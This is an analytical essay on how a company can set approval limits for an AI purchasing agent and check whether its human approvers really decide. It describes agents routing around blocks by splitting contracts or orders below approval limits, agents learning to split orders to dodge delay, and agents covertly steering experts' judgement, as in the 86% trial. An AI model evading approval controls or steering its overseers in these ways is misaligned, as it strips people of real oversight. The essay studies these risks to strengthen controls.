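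The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outsider. Users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval. If the program is running with no user to ask, it shuts the agent down.

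The two limits catch different problems. If the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions at random, three false alarms in a row would happen about once in 16 million attempts (0.004³). A run of three therefore suggests that the agent keeps trying something risky or that the classifier has misunderstood the task, and a person can find out which. The limit of twenty catches an agent that mixes risky attempts with harmless steps.

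Letting a blocked agent look for another way is riskier in purchasing. An agent that cannot sign the €60,000 carton contract might discover that three one-year contracts for €20,000 each need approval only from someone less senior. The medicines maker should therefore freeze all of the agent's dealings with that supplier until someone has decided on the contract. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

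### What an approval request should contain

IMDA recommends short, clear requests that state the risk and do not bury the approver in logs. For the carton contract, the finance director might receive this:

| Part of the request | Content (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Sign a three-year contract for cartons |
| Total commitment | €60,000 |
| Reason for escalation | Above €50,000; the head of legal is reviewing the terms separately |
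| Facts checked by software | Supplier on file for four years; bank account unchanged; clauses 9 and 14 differ from the approved form |
| Agent's reason | About €1,300 a year cheaper than the current supplier |
| Reversibility | No right to leave before the end of year three |
| Effect of refusal | The current supplier continues at the old price |
| Deadline | Wednesday, 17:00, then the deputy decides |
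| Possible answers | Approve, refuse, or return with changes |

The request separates facts that software has checked from the agent's own reasons, because the agent may have misunderstood the contract. IMDA suggests that a request could also include a confidence score. Given how much agents overestimate their success, the company should include the score only after correcting it against past results.

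Technical actions need to be explained in plain language to the person approving them. CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese company Tencent, does this for complex commands before it asks for approval. In one of IMDA's examples, CodeBuddy explains that a command will make a compressed backup of a database and leave the original unchanged. Such an explanation helps only if it is accurate, so the approver should be able to open the original command or, in the finance director's case, the contract.

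The approver also needs to know what an approval covers and how long it lasts. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project. A permanent approval changes what the agent may do alone, so whoever sets that limit should grant it. CodeBuddy can still require new approval if a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier.

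A yes or no from the approver is enough for simple requests. For complex requests, IMDA suggests letting the approver edit the agent's plan. For high-risk requests, it suggests requiring the approver to give a written reason for approving or rejecting them.

### When nobody answers

An approver may be ill, on a flight or busy. The SAFR paper, as quoted by Boksic, describes escalation today as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. A company needs to decide in advance how long each approver has, who the deputy is, and what happens if neither replies.

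The finance director's deputy must also have authority for at least €60,000, so the purchasing manager cannot fill in. The company should appoint the deputy, because an agent that could choose its own approver might pick the most lenient one. If the director and the deputy each answer 90% of requests in time, independently of each other, 1% of requests get no answer in time. That share will be higher in August if they take their holidays at the same time.

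When approvers are unreachable, IMDA recommends refusing by default. This has a cost. Suppose the carton supplier's offer includes a €2,000 discount that expires on Friday. If the contract is wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong contract costs the full €60,000, refusing is cheaper on average when

*p* · €60,000 > (1 − *p*) · €2,000,

which means when *p* is above about 3.2%. With the 1% error rate from the invoices, it would be cheaper to let the contract through.

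But a rule that silence means approval would soon raise the error rate, because fraudsters could send their proposals on a Friday evening or during the finance director's holiday, when they know nobody will look. Refusal by default removes that opportunity. The company can lose fewer discounts by appointing a second deputy or letting the agent ask the supplier for more time.

Slow answers also cost money. Suppose each hour of waiting costs the company an average of €2 per invoice, and the purchasing manager takes six hours to reply. A review then costs €32 instead of €20, and the break-even amount rises from €2,500 to €4,000. As with a reviewer who misses errors, the company can gain more by improving the review than by raising the agent's limit.

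In an emergency, refusing an action can be the most dangerous response. For example, the vaccine lorry might break down at night, when the manager is asleep, and a replacement might cost €4,000, which is over the agent's limit. To prepare for this, the company can give the agent a separate emergency limit of €5,000 that applies only to carriers on an approved list, and only when the lorry's own temperature sensor reports a fault. The software can check both conditions without relying on the agent, and the manager reviews the decision in the morning.

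The record should distinguish requests that lapsed from requests that a person refused. If a fifth of all requests lapse, the company needs more approvers or fewer escalations, but it cannot learn this from a log that lists lapsed requests as refusals.

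## Small decisions that add up to a large one

Over a year, the medicines maker's agent places 100 orders of €2,400 each with one supplier of laboratory plastics. Each order is below the €2,500 limit, so the agent acts alone. The orders total €240,000, although a single contract for that amount would have gone to the finance director.

With the company's usual figures, a €20 check of a €2,400 order prevents an expected loss of €19.20, so the orders were not worth reviewing one at a time. But most of the possible faults would affect all the orders. The supplier may be a sham, its prices may be too high, or the laboratory may not need the goods. If there is a 1% chance of a fault that affects all 100 orders, one €70 review by the finance director prevents an expected loss of €2,160. The decision to spend €240,000 with this supplier was worth reviewing, but the company set its limit per order.

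Such a total can build up innocently, for example when someone keeps running out of pipettes. People also split purchases on purpose, and economists have studied how buyers behave around spending limits.

### How people behave around a limit

If a limit changes how people buy, contracts bunch just below it. Economists usually measure the bunching in four steps:

1. Sort the contracts into narrow bands by value and count each band.
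2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands next to the limit.
3. Use the curve to estimate how many contracts those bands would hold if there were no limit.
4. Calculate the excess: (actual − expected) / expected.

If the curve predicts 40 orders between €2,400 and €2,500 and the company finds 100, the excess is 150%. Some of that may be harmless, because prices cluster at round numbers. Comparing the orders with those from the years before the limit existed helps show how much of the excess is due to the limit.

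Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, made that comparison in the Czech Republic. A 2006 reform let officials choose which firms to invite to bid when the contract's estimated value was below a new limit. Contracts soon bunched under the limits, and the manipulated ones were three times as likely to go to firms that could hide their owners. In a 2015 draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, they estimated that just below the limit, prices relative to the official estimate were higher for these firms than for firms with known owners, by 8.9 percentage points in construction and 6.3 in services. There is no obvious reason why hidden ownership would improve the work, so corruption is a plausible explanation.

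Italian officials seem to have had better reasons for dodging limits. In *Procurement with Manipulation*, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues (2022) examined public works from 2000 to 2005, when officials had more freedom to choose bidders below €200,000 and €300,000. They found 88% more contracts than expected just under the first limit and 124% more under the second. Only bodies with appointed leaders, such as ministries and the road authority, dodged the limits. At these bodies, the manipulation cut delays by 15% and cost overruns by 17% at the lower limit, and both by 35% at the higher one. It raised the discounts that bidders offered by 4% at the lower limit but reduced them by 11% at the higher one. The same firms also won more often, which could reflect either favouritism or a preference for builders who finish on time.

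In the United States, the limit for simplified purchasing rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in the 2011 budget year, and the cluster of contracts just below the limit moved with it. Carril's *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (2021) found that contracts between the old and new limits then had 32% lower cost overruns and 7% shorter delays. He estimated that the best limit would be $345,000, based partly on his estimate that officials who share the government's aims handle more than 82% of purchases. If they handled a smaller share, the best limit would be lower.

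Purchases can bunch just under a limit without anyone splitting them. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, give the example of a Colombian official who needs something worth $7,250 when the limit is $7,112. The official can lower the estimate to $6,900 or illegally divide the purchase into two $4,000 contracts. US rules also forbid splitting purchases to stay under the limit, and Carril found little sign of it. The bunching looked almost the same among offices that had bought only once from a given firm that year. The number of contracts also rose when the limit went up, but it should have fallen if officials had been splitting purchases and no longer needed to.

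### When more freedom helped

The Italian and US results suggest that strict rules can make purchasing worse. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly through a field experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, with 600 government buyers of ordinary goods such as paper and cleaning products. Normally, an outside auditor had to approve each purchase before payment and could delay it by demanding more documents. Some buyers, chosen at random, received about $1,000 in cash that they could spend without this approval. For their other purchases, a fixed list limited which documents the auditor could demand.

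Prices fell by 9% on average, with no loss of quality. The reduction ranged from zero where auditors approved purchases promptly to 20% where they left many approvals until the end of the budget year. The experiment is therefore better evidence against obstructive approvers than against approval in general. Buyers would have gained nothing by splitting a purchase, because the cash balance capped how much they could spend freely at one time.

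### Which of these motives an agent could have

An agent can serve someone who stands to gain from a bribe or a relative's contract, even though it has no such interest itself. For example, a manager might tell it to order in small batches, or a supplier might suggest that two invoices would be "easier to process".

Avoiding delay is a more likely reason for an agent to split orders. Suppose a developer trains a purchasing agent by rewarding every order it completes the same day. One order for €4,800 waits six hours for the purchasing manager's approval, but two orders for €2,400 each go through at once. Training would favour splitting, even if nobody had intended it and the agent had no concept of evading a control. An agent could also split orders for a sensible reason, such as saving storage space.

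The Italian officials' better results carry over less easily to AI agents. The officials may have known which builders were reliable, and an agent would need good records of builders' past performance to make similar choices. Elections may also have restrained Italian mayors, and software has no obvious equivalent.

Direct evidence that agents split orders on their own is hard to find. A related experiment, *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), tests whether purchasing agents under pressure will use a cheap vendor that lacks a required certificate. One message tells the agent that audits almost never happen, and another says that a different office did the same without trouble. Using that vendor breaks a rule outright, whereas splitting an order technically keeps each purchase within the limit.

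A company could test its own agent by giving it a series of €4,800 purchases, requiring approval above €2,500 in only half of them, and counting how often the agent places two orders instead of one in each half. It could also look for bunching just below the approval limit in its real orders, then move the limit to an odd amount such as €2,370 and check whether the bunching moves too.

### One mistake made 10,000 times

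Small decisions can also add up because the same error affects all of them. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 payments a year, averaging €1,000, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong and losing the full amount. The expected loss is

10,000 × 0.01 × €1,000 = €100,000.

If the errors are independent, about 100 payments go wrong each year, and in 95% of years the loss is between roughly €80,000 and €120,000, which the company can budget for.

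Now suppose all the errors have one cause. For example, an update to the AI model might make the agent mistake credit notes, which record money a supplier owes the company, for bills. In the extreme case, there is a 99% chance that every payment is right and a 1% chance that every payment is wrong. The expected loss is still €100,000, but the company now loses €10 million in one year out of a hundred.

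Most real cases lie in between. If *n* decisions each lose *L* with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the total loss is

*L* · √(*n* · *p* · (1 − *p*) · (1 + (*n* − 1) · *ρ*)).

| Correlation between errors | Expected yearly loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €100,000 | about €10,000 |
| 0.01 | €100,000 | about €100,000 |
| 1 | €100,000 | about €1 million |

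A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to notice in a few hundred cases, but it makes the yearly loss ten times as variable. The break-even formula does not account for this because it uses only the expected loss.

Clerks who learn from the same manual also make correlated errors, but a hundred of them will usually misread an unclear instruction in several ways, and one may ask what it means. An agent may apply the same misreading everywhere, as Australia's Robodebt software did with people's yearly income. A second agent built on the same model may make the same mistake when it checks the first one's work.

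Approving a purchasing rule or a model update can be a material decision even if every payment it affects is small. The amount at risk is roughly the number of payments the agent will make before somebody notices a fault, multiplied by the loss on each. If the agent makes 200 payments a week, a fault takes three weeks to notice and each faulty payment loses €1,000, an update puts €600,000 at risk, so the finance director should approve it. If the new version handles only 5% of payments for those three weeks, it puts €30,000 at risk, which is within the purchasing manager's limit, but the company has to run both versions side by side during that time. The company also needs a supplier that lets it choose when to update, because otherwise the model could change without anyone's approval.

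### Limits on the total

The most direct remedy is an aggregate limit, which caps the total across many decisions. A spending session is a small example that covers one supplier for a few days. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, checks the size of each payment and also rejects the payment if adding it would exceed any other limit.

The medicines maker can calculate a limit per supplier the same way it calculates its limit per order. Reviewing a supplier's recent orders takes the purchasing manager an hour, which costs €60. If the orders behind 1% of these running totals share a fault, and the manager finds 80% of those faults, the break-even amount is 60/(0.01 × 0.8) = €7,500. If that limit applied to any 30-day period, the agent could place three of its €2,400 orders for plastics, and the fourth would go to the manager. The manager could then ask how much the laboratory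 will need over the year and send the whole purchase to the finance director.

A limit per supplier is not enough, because the agent could buy the same plastics from five suppliers, so the company also needs a limit per purpose. A daily limit caps the damage if someone hijacks the agent at night. A patient fraudster could still take €7,200 every 30 days, or almost €88,000 a year, unless there is also a yearly limit.

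Each added limit causes some delay. A busy week before a factory inspection may use up the daily allowance and hold up an urgent order for filters. The software must also count every agent's orders towards the same total, and reserve the money as soon as it allows an order. Otherwise, it could approve ten simultaneous orders against the same €2,500. Under *AESP*, when permissions overlap, the most permissive matching policy applies, so one carelessly written permission can cancel a stricter limit. The medicines maker should apply the strictest matching policy instead.

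### Linking related orders

Software can look for related orders and treat them as one, instead of capping totals. Ivars and Olave Cruz link contracts if the same buyer offers the same type of contract within seven days, the durations differ by less than seven days, and the values are within 30% of each other. Under a similar rule, the software would combine two €2,400 orders for plastics placed on Monday and Wednesday and send them to the purchasing manager as one €4,800 purchase.

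The two economists acknowledge that the rule is easy to evade. It would miss orders eight days apart, or a pair worth €2,400 and €1,500. It would also flag innocent orders, such as gloves that two laboratories happen to need in the same week. If it flags 50 innocent pairs a month, reviewing them costs €1,000.

A company has better information about its own agent than economists have about Colombian officials. It can number each staff request and add up every order the agent places to fulfil that request, whatever the dates and amounts. Connecting the purchasing and request systems takes work, and the method fails if the agent can create request numbers itself.

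A short delay makes linking more useful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a clearance period before transactions become final, to give people time to intervene. If the medicines maker sends its routine orders once a day, software can compare the whole day's orders before any of them binds the company. Urgent orders would need an exception, which a fraudster could try to use.

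### Checking a sample below the limit

The company can also have someone check a random sample of the orders that the agent placed alone. Suppose it checks 2% of 10,000 orders a year at €20 each, for a total of €4,000, and the reviewer recognises 80% of faulty orders. The chance of catching any single bad order is only 1.6%. If all 100 orders for plastics are faulty, however, the chance of catching at least one is

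1 − (1 − 0.016)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 80%.

Sampling is therefore much better at finding a repeated mistake than a single one, which makes it a good complement to a limit on size. But it is slow: on average, the agent would place about 62 faulty orders, worth €150,000, before the reviewer caught one, whereas the supplier limit would stop the fourth.

The reviewer must also check the supplier's history, because a €2,400 order for plastics looks normal on its own. The company has to choose the sample at random, since anyone who knows that checks happen on Fridays can avoid them by ordering on Thursday.

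The Pakistani buyers faced this kind of check, because auditors could still examine their cash purchases after the year ended. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article on the experiment, suggests giving buyers more freedom and auditing them rigorously afterwards. That works best when the company can still recover the money or stop the next order.

### A safety margin, as auditors use

Auditors have a standard method for handling errors that are individually small but matter in total. Suppose they set overall materiality, the size at which errors would matter to readers of a company's financial statements, at €500,000. If they looked only for errors of that size, they could miss €200,000 in each of three accounts, or €600,000 in all. International auditing standards therefore require a lower working figure, called performance materiality, so that uncorrected and undetected errors together are unlikely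 to exceed overall materiality. Auditors commonly set it at 50% to 75% of overall materiality, and go lower if they expect more errors.

The medicines maker could do the same by lowering its limit per order from €2,500 to €1,500. If 1,000 orders a year fall between the two amounts, averaging €2,000, the extra reviews cost €20,000 and prevent €16,000 in expected losses. The company would then pay a net €4,000 a year for a smaller possible total, provided the extra work does not make the manager less careful.

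The margin suits scattered, honest mistakes. It does little against splitting, because 160 orders of €1,500 also come to €240,000.

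## Whether the person who approves really decides

The company relies on the purchasing manager to judge any order above the agent's limit, but the manager may know only what the agent has written about it.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and depends on who has the information. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. Some of the projects would be disastrous, so neither will pick one blindly. A superior who has learned enough chooses the project. If their interests are reasonably close, a superior who has not learned enough can still refuse the subordinate's proposal but has no grounds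 to, and so does best to accept it.

The finance director may be in this position with the €60,000 carton contract. Suppose the director knows only that the agent expects to save €3,900 over three years and that about 1% of its proposals are wrong. Approving the contract unread has an expected saving of about €3,860 and an expected loss of €600. A director with no other information should therefore approve it and, for the same reason, the next hundred contracts like it. Requiring the signature would delay the contracts and put a name on record, but it would not prevent any errors.

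This limits the catch rate. If the director forms an independent view in 30% of cases and approves the rest, the catch rate cannot exceed 30%. Refusing some of the rest at random would stop a few more bad contracts, but it would stop good ones at the same rate.

Deferring to a subordinate can be sensible. Aghion and Tirole point out that a superior who often overrules people discourages them from gathering information, so the superior can do better by interfering less. That reason mostly doesn't apply to an AI agent, which will research suppliers just as thoroughly after a refusal. Deference also does little harm if the agent knows more than the approver and is working towards the same ends. But the company added the approver partly for cases where those conditions don't hold, such as when a forged letter has misled the agent or an attacker has hijacked it.

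### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how often people stop a dangerous action when an agent asks for permission. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do programming work with Claude Code. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

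The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the check allowed. The other two numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
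| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

In this test, people rarely caught what the software check missed. They stopped only 5% of the commands it allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Adding a tester behind the check would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more requests compared with about 17% early on, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit could explain the fall, but testers who work quickly may also reach 50 requests more often, in which case part of the fall reflects differences between testers. If the purchasing manager's catch rate fell to 5%, the break-even amount would rise to €40,000, and almost none of the manager's reviews would be worth their cost.

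Anthropic's data on ordinary use suggest the same habit. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to carry out individual actions. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But many users have stopped deciding case by case. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

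When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, by contrast, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan covers the purpose and method of the work, and users are likely to have opinions about these. They may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the figure is evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they notice dangerous ones.

Anthropic then looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. An AI model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work. The sample also contains only flagged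 sessions, and the software may flag different kinds of behaviour in the two modes.

The experiment is stronger evidence because the testers and the automated check judged the same commands. But the testers worked in an artificial environment, and they might have read more carefully if mistakes could have damaged their own projects. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it benefits when agents run longer without interruption. These reservations are unlikely to reverse the result, since quadrupling the testers' catch rate would have raised it to only 54%. The result is less certain to apply to a finance director who reads two contracts a week.

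The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This may be because the automated check missed 11% of the planted commands, and because someone who examines one important change has more time for it than someone answering the fiftieth request of the day. The experiment did not measure how well people review a single important change.

### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

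Unlike the planted commands, many of the decisions that reach a finance director have no right answer. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a person may formally approve a decision without having made it. They cite a trial in which people chose the option their agent covertly favoured 86% of the time.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, an analysis to do with Claude Code. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) summarises the work, which appeared in October. A fictional farming cooperative offered its members an advisory service, and the analysts had to recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. On the way they faced four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

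- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost
- compare how farms changed over time, or compare their levels after statistical adjustment
- estimate the effect on enrolled farms only, or on the whole membership
- count every farm equally, or give farms that produce more a greater weight.

Both options were defensible each time. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, so the choices could largely determine the recommendation.

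For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the analyst's agent would favour, without the analyst's knowledge. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, falsify nothing, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The comparison group for each decision was the analysts whose agent favoured the other option. It was not a group working without AI. The size of the agent's influence is therefore

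Pr(choose A | agent favours A) − Pr(choose A | agent favours B).

If the agent had no influence, the difference would be zero and analysts would match its preference 50% of the time by chance. Herdağdelen and colleagues found a difference of 72 percentage points, which corresponds to 86% in one group and 14% in the other. This is what we would expect if the agent had decided 72% of the choices and the analysts had made the rest independently of its preference.

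The effect of the agent's preference on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). But the preferences assigned for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that earlier steps can lead an approver to a conclusion even when the approver makes the final choice freely. The finance director faces the same risk if the agent has already decided which suppliers to compare and which costs to count.

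Most analysts were unaware of how much the agent had affected them. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick reports that analysts who followed the agent every time were as confident as everyone else. Asking approvers whether they made up their own minds is therefore a poor way to find out.

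The trial was limited to one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Almost a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They also instructed the agent to favour one side, which an ordinary agent might do less firmly. However, an agent without such instructions chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. Ordinary agents therefore also favour certain options, and these may be the same at every company that uses the same model.

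Both options were reasonable, so the trial shows who decided but not that anyone decided badly. Eleven other analysts did the task without AI. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with the agent. According to 新智元, these eleven had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill. Also, 55% of eleven is only six people. Still, an agent could plausibly improve the parts of an analysis that someone can check while taking over the parts that depend on judgement.

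### Automation bias in experts

Experience may protect approvers less than a company would expect. In the trial, neither experience, education nor trust in AI reliably changed the agent's influence, according to IT之家. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a 2013 study by Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks possible tumours. The six most skilled readers detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software, while the other 44 did slightly better on the easier ones.

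The same article describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted that the listing price had influenced them, while the estate agents mostly credited the property's features and their own judgement.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed in a 1999 simulated flight task that automation bias produces two kinds of error. Some participants missed events that their computer aid failed to announce, and some followed the aid's instructions when those instructions were wrong. In both cases, the instruments in front of them showed the correct information. The manager at the medicines maker would make the first kind of error by overlooking a changed bank account that the agent did not mention, and the second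 by approving the agent's claim that a price is normal while last year's much lower invoice is open on the screen.

### Where people add something

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 human experts and 16 AI agents in 24 matches of a question-answering game. The experts could hand a question to an agent without seeing its answer first, or look at its answer and decide whether to adopt it. Teams of people and agents did better than either alone. The experts missed 3.7% of their opportunities to use a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them 1.5% of the time.

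A quiz suits this kind of teamwork because experts usually know which subjects they know. But Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to do better than either when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate.

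An approver is most useful on decisions where people have better information or skill than the agent. A purchasing manager, for example, may know that a supplier's plant is about to close when that isn't in any file the agent can read. The manager probably adds less than a simple program would when checking an invoice against an order line by line.

### Giving the approver a real decision

A company can try to restore the approver's judgement by asking them fewer, larger questions, requiring a written reason, providing independent information, or having them decide before they see the agent's recommendation. The evidence for these measures is uneven.

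The main evidence for asking people fewer, larger questions is Anthropic's usage data, in which people rejected plans 13 times as often as individual actions. The medicines maker could ask the finance director once a year about buying €240,000 of laboratory plastics instead of asking the purchasing manager about many separate orders. The testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands after 50 requests, which is another reason to ask less often. But even when fresh they stopped only 17% of them, so asking less often would not have been enough.

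The share of requests that are faulty also matters. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If 10 of 1,000 invoices are wrong, the purchasing manager is also looking for one in a hundred. Suppose software clears the routine invoices and sends the manager 100 doubtful ones, of which 8 are wrong. The manager now reads a tenth as many invoices, and about one in twelve is wrong, but the other two wrong invoices never reach the manager.

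The written reason that IMDA suggests for high-risk requests has some experimental support. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that participants in a flight simulation made fewer errors from automation bias when they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But the analysts in the 86% trial also had to explain their choices, and most of them repeated the agent's arguments. A finance director could likewise copy the agent's reason when asked for a written one.

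The company should therefore ask the director for something the agent's summary does not contain, such as the strongest reason to refuse and one fact the director has checked elsewhere. KIberblick reports that the agent in the trial rarely explained why a competent person might prefer the other option. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The researchers suggest that agents present the best argument for each option. This is sensible but still needs testing.

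The need for independent information follows most directly from Aghion and Tirole's theory, since an approver who relies entirely on the agent for information cannot have real authority. For a payment, the approver might check the bank statement or the warehouse count, or phone the supplier. The agent's confidence score is a poor substitute. Gor and colleagues found that when people and AI disagreed in the quiz, the AI's stated confidence was close to useless for telling who was right.

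Skitka and colleagues' participants had accurate instruments and still followed the aid, so making the information available is not enough. The approval form can require the director to enter a figure from the independent source, such as the price on last year's contract, before the "approve" button works. This takes longer, so it is worth doing only for decisions where a wrong answer would be expensive.

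Having approvers decide before they see the agent's recommendation is meant to keep them from using it as their starting point. In the 86% trial, the agent stated its preference in 77% of decisions before the analyst had taken a position. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that made people think first, including one that asked for their own answer before showing the AI's. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people liked them less.

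Forming an opinion early only partly protects people from deferring to the agent. When analysts in the trial had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed with them. People can also hold on to a wrong first answer. In the quiz, when an AI suggestion agreed with an expert's initial mistake, under-reliance on AI rose to 60.7%.

For the carton contract, the software could show the finance director the suppliers' offers and ask for a choice before revealing the agent's recommendation. It should record both the first and the final choice. If the director first disagrees with the agent on 30 out of 100 contracts and then switches to its recommendation on 18 of them, the company can check later whether those 18 changes were improvements. They may well be, because the agent might have noticed a penalty clause that the director missed.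 This procedure could double the cost of the director's time on a contract, from €70 to €140. For a €60,000 contract, the company would recover the extra €70 if the catch rate rose by about 12 percentage points.

### Why a low override rate proves little

IMDA recommends auditing human oversight regularly. One indicator is the override rate, the share of proposals that approvers reject or modify, because a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. It may also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. If a share *p* of proposals is wrong, the reviewer stops a share *d* of those and wrongly stops a share *f* of the good ones, then

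override rate = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

With 1% of proposals wrong, four very different reviewers would produce these rates:

| Reviewer (invented example) | Catch rate | Good proposals stopped | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with no false alarms | 80% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Careful but cautious | 80% | 5% | 5.75% |
| Refuses at random | 5.75% | 5.75% | 5.75% |

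The override rate cannot distinguish the last two reviewers. It also takes a long time to distinguish the first two, because a careful reviewer with no false alarms has a 45% chance of refusing nothing in 100 cases. Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse, since approvers could meet it by refusing harmless orders.

Response time can rule out a proper review but cannot prove that one took place. Adults read English non-fiction at about 240 words a minute, so a 5,000-word contract takes around 21 minutes. A director who approves it after 40 seconds has not read it, but an hour's delay may only mean that the director was doing something else. The software could also record whether the director opened the contract and the independent source, which would be better evidence than response time.

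IMDA also suggests looking for approvers whose decisions differ markedly from their colleagues'. Such a difference could reveal someone who is colluding with a supplier. But if almost everyone approves requests without reading them, the approver who stands out may be the only one who reads them.

### Planting faulty proposals

A seeded-flaw test measures the catch rate directly, because the company knows which proposals are wrong. Anthropic's experiment was one such test. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to run these tests on the people who approve their most important decisions, and give two precedents from other fields. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray displays and records how often the screeners notice them. Clinical laboratories have to analyse samples whose results only the tester knows, and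 can face sanctions if they do badly.

At the medicines maker, the head of audit could run the test as follows:

1. Write faulty proposals that resemble real risks, such as a supplier's changed bank account, an unlimited indemnity on page nine, or a price twice last year's.
2. Put them in the ordinary queue at random times, including late in the day, in the agent's usual format and with a plausible recommendation.
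3. Mark them in the software so that an approved test cannot send money or sign anything.
4. Record the decision and the time it took, then tell the reviewer about the test.

If the purchasing manager stops 32 of 40 planted invoices, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 91%. The reviews cost €800. The company should report the catch rate separately for each type of flaw, because a manager who notices every doubled price may miss every changed bank account. It also needs to check a sample of refused proposals, since a manager could reach a 100% catch rate by refusing everything.

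The test can overstate how well people do on real cases. Pistillo and colleagues note that reviewers may behave differently when they suspect a test. Planted flaws also make flaws more common, which makes people better at finding them. This second effect is useful while the tests continue, because the manager pays more attention to real invoices too. But projected images cannot replace realistic attempts to beat the system. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers got banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those testers knew the system well, as a dishonest supplier might after a few years of dealing with a company.

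Seeded flaws can test approvers only when a proposal is clearly wrong. For matters of judgement, the company can use a coin flip, as the 86% trial did. Suppose its buyers have independently judged two suppliers equally good for each of 40 purchases. For each purchase, software randomly picks the supplier the agent will recommend, and the agent makes an honest case for it. The company has told its approvers that it runs such tests, but not when. If the finance director picks supplier A in 17 of the 20 cases where the agent recommends A, and in 3 of the 20 where it recommends B, the agent's influence is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. The agent then has real authority over most of the purchases, even though the director has formal authority over all 40. The company could repeat the test, showing the director the offers before the agent's recommendation, to see whether the agent's influence falls.

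## Who answers for the decision

A materiality threshold determines who makes a decision and therefore who has to explain it afterwards. A finance director who signs whatever contracts the agent recommends still has to answer for them.

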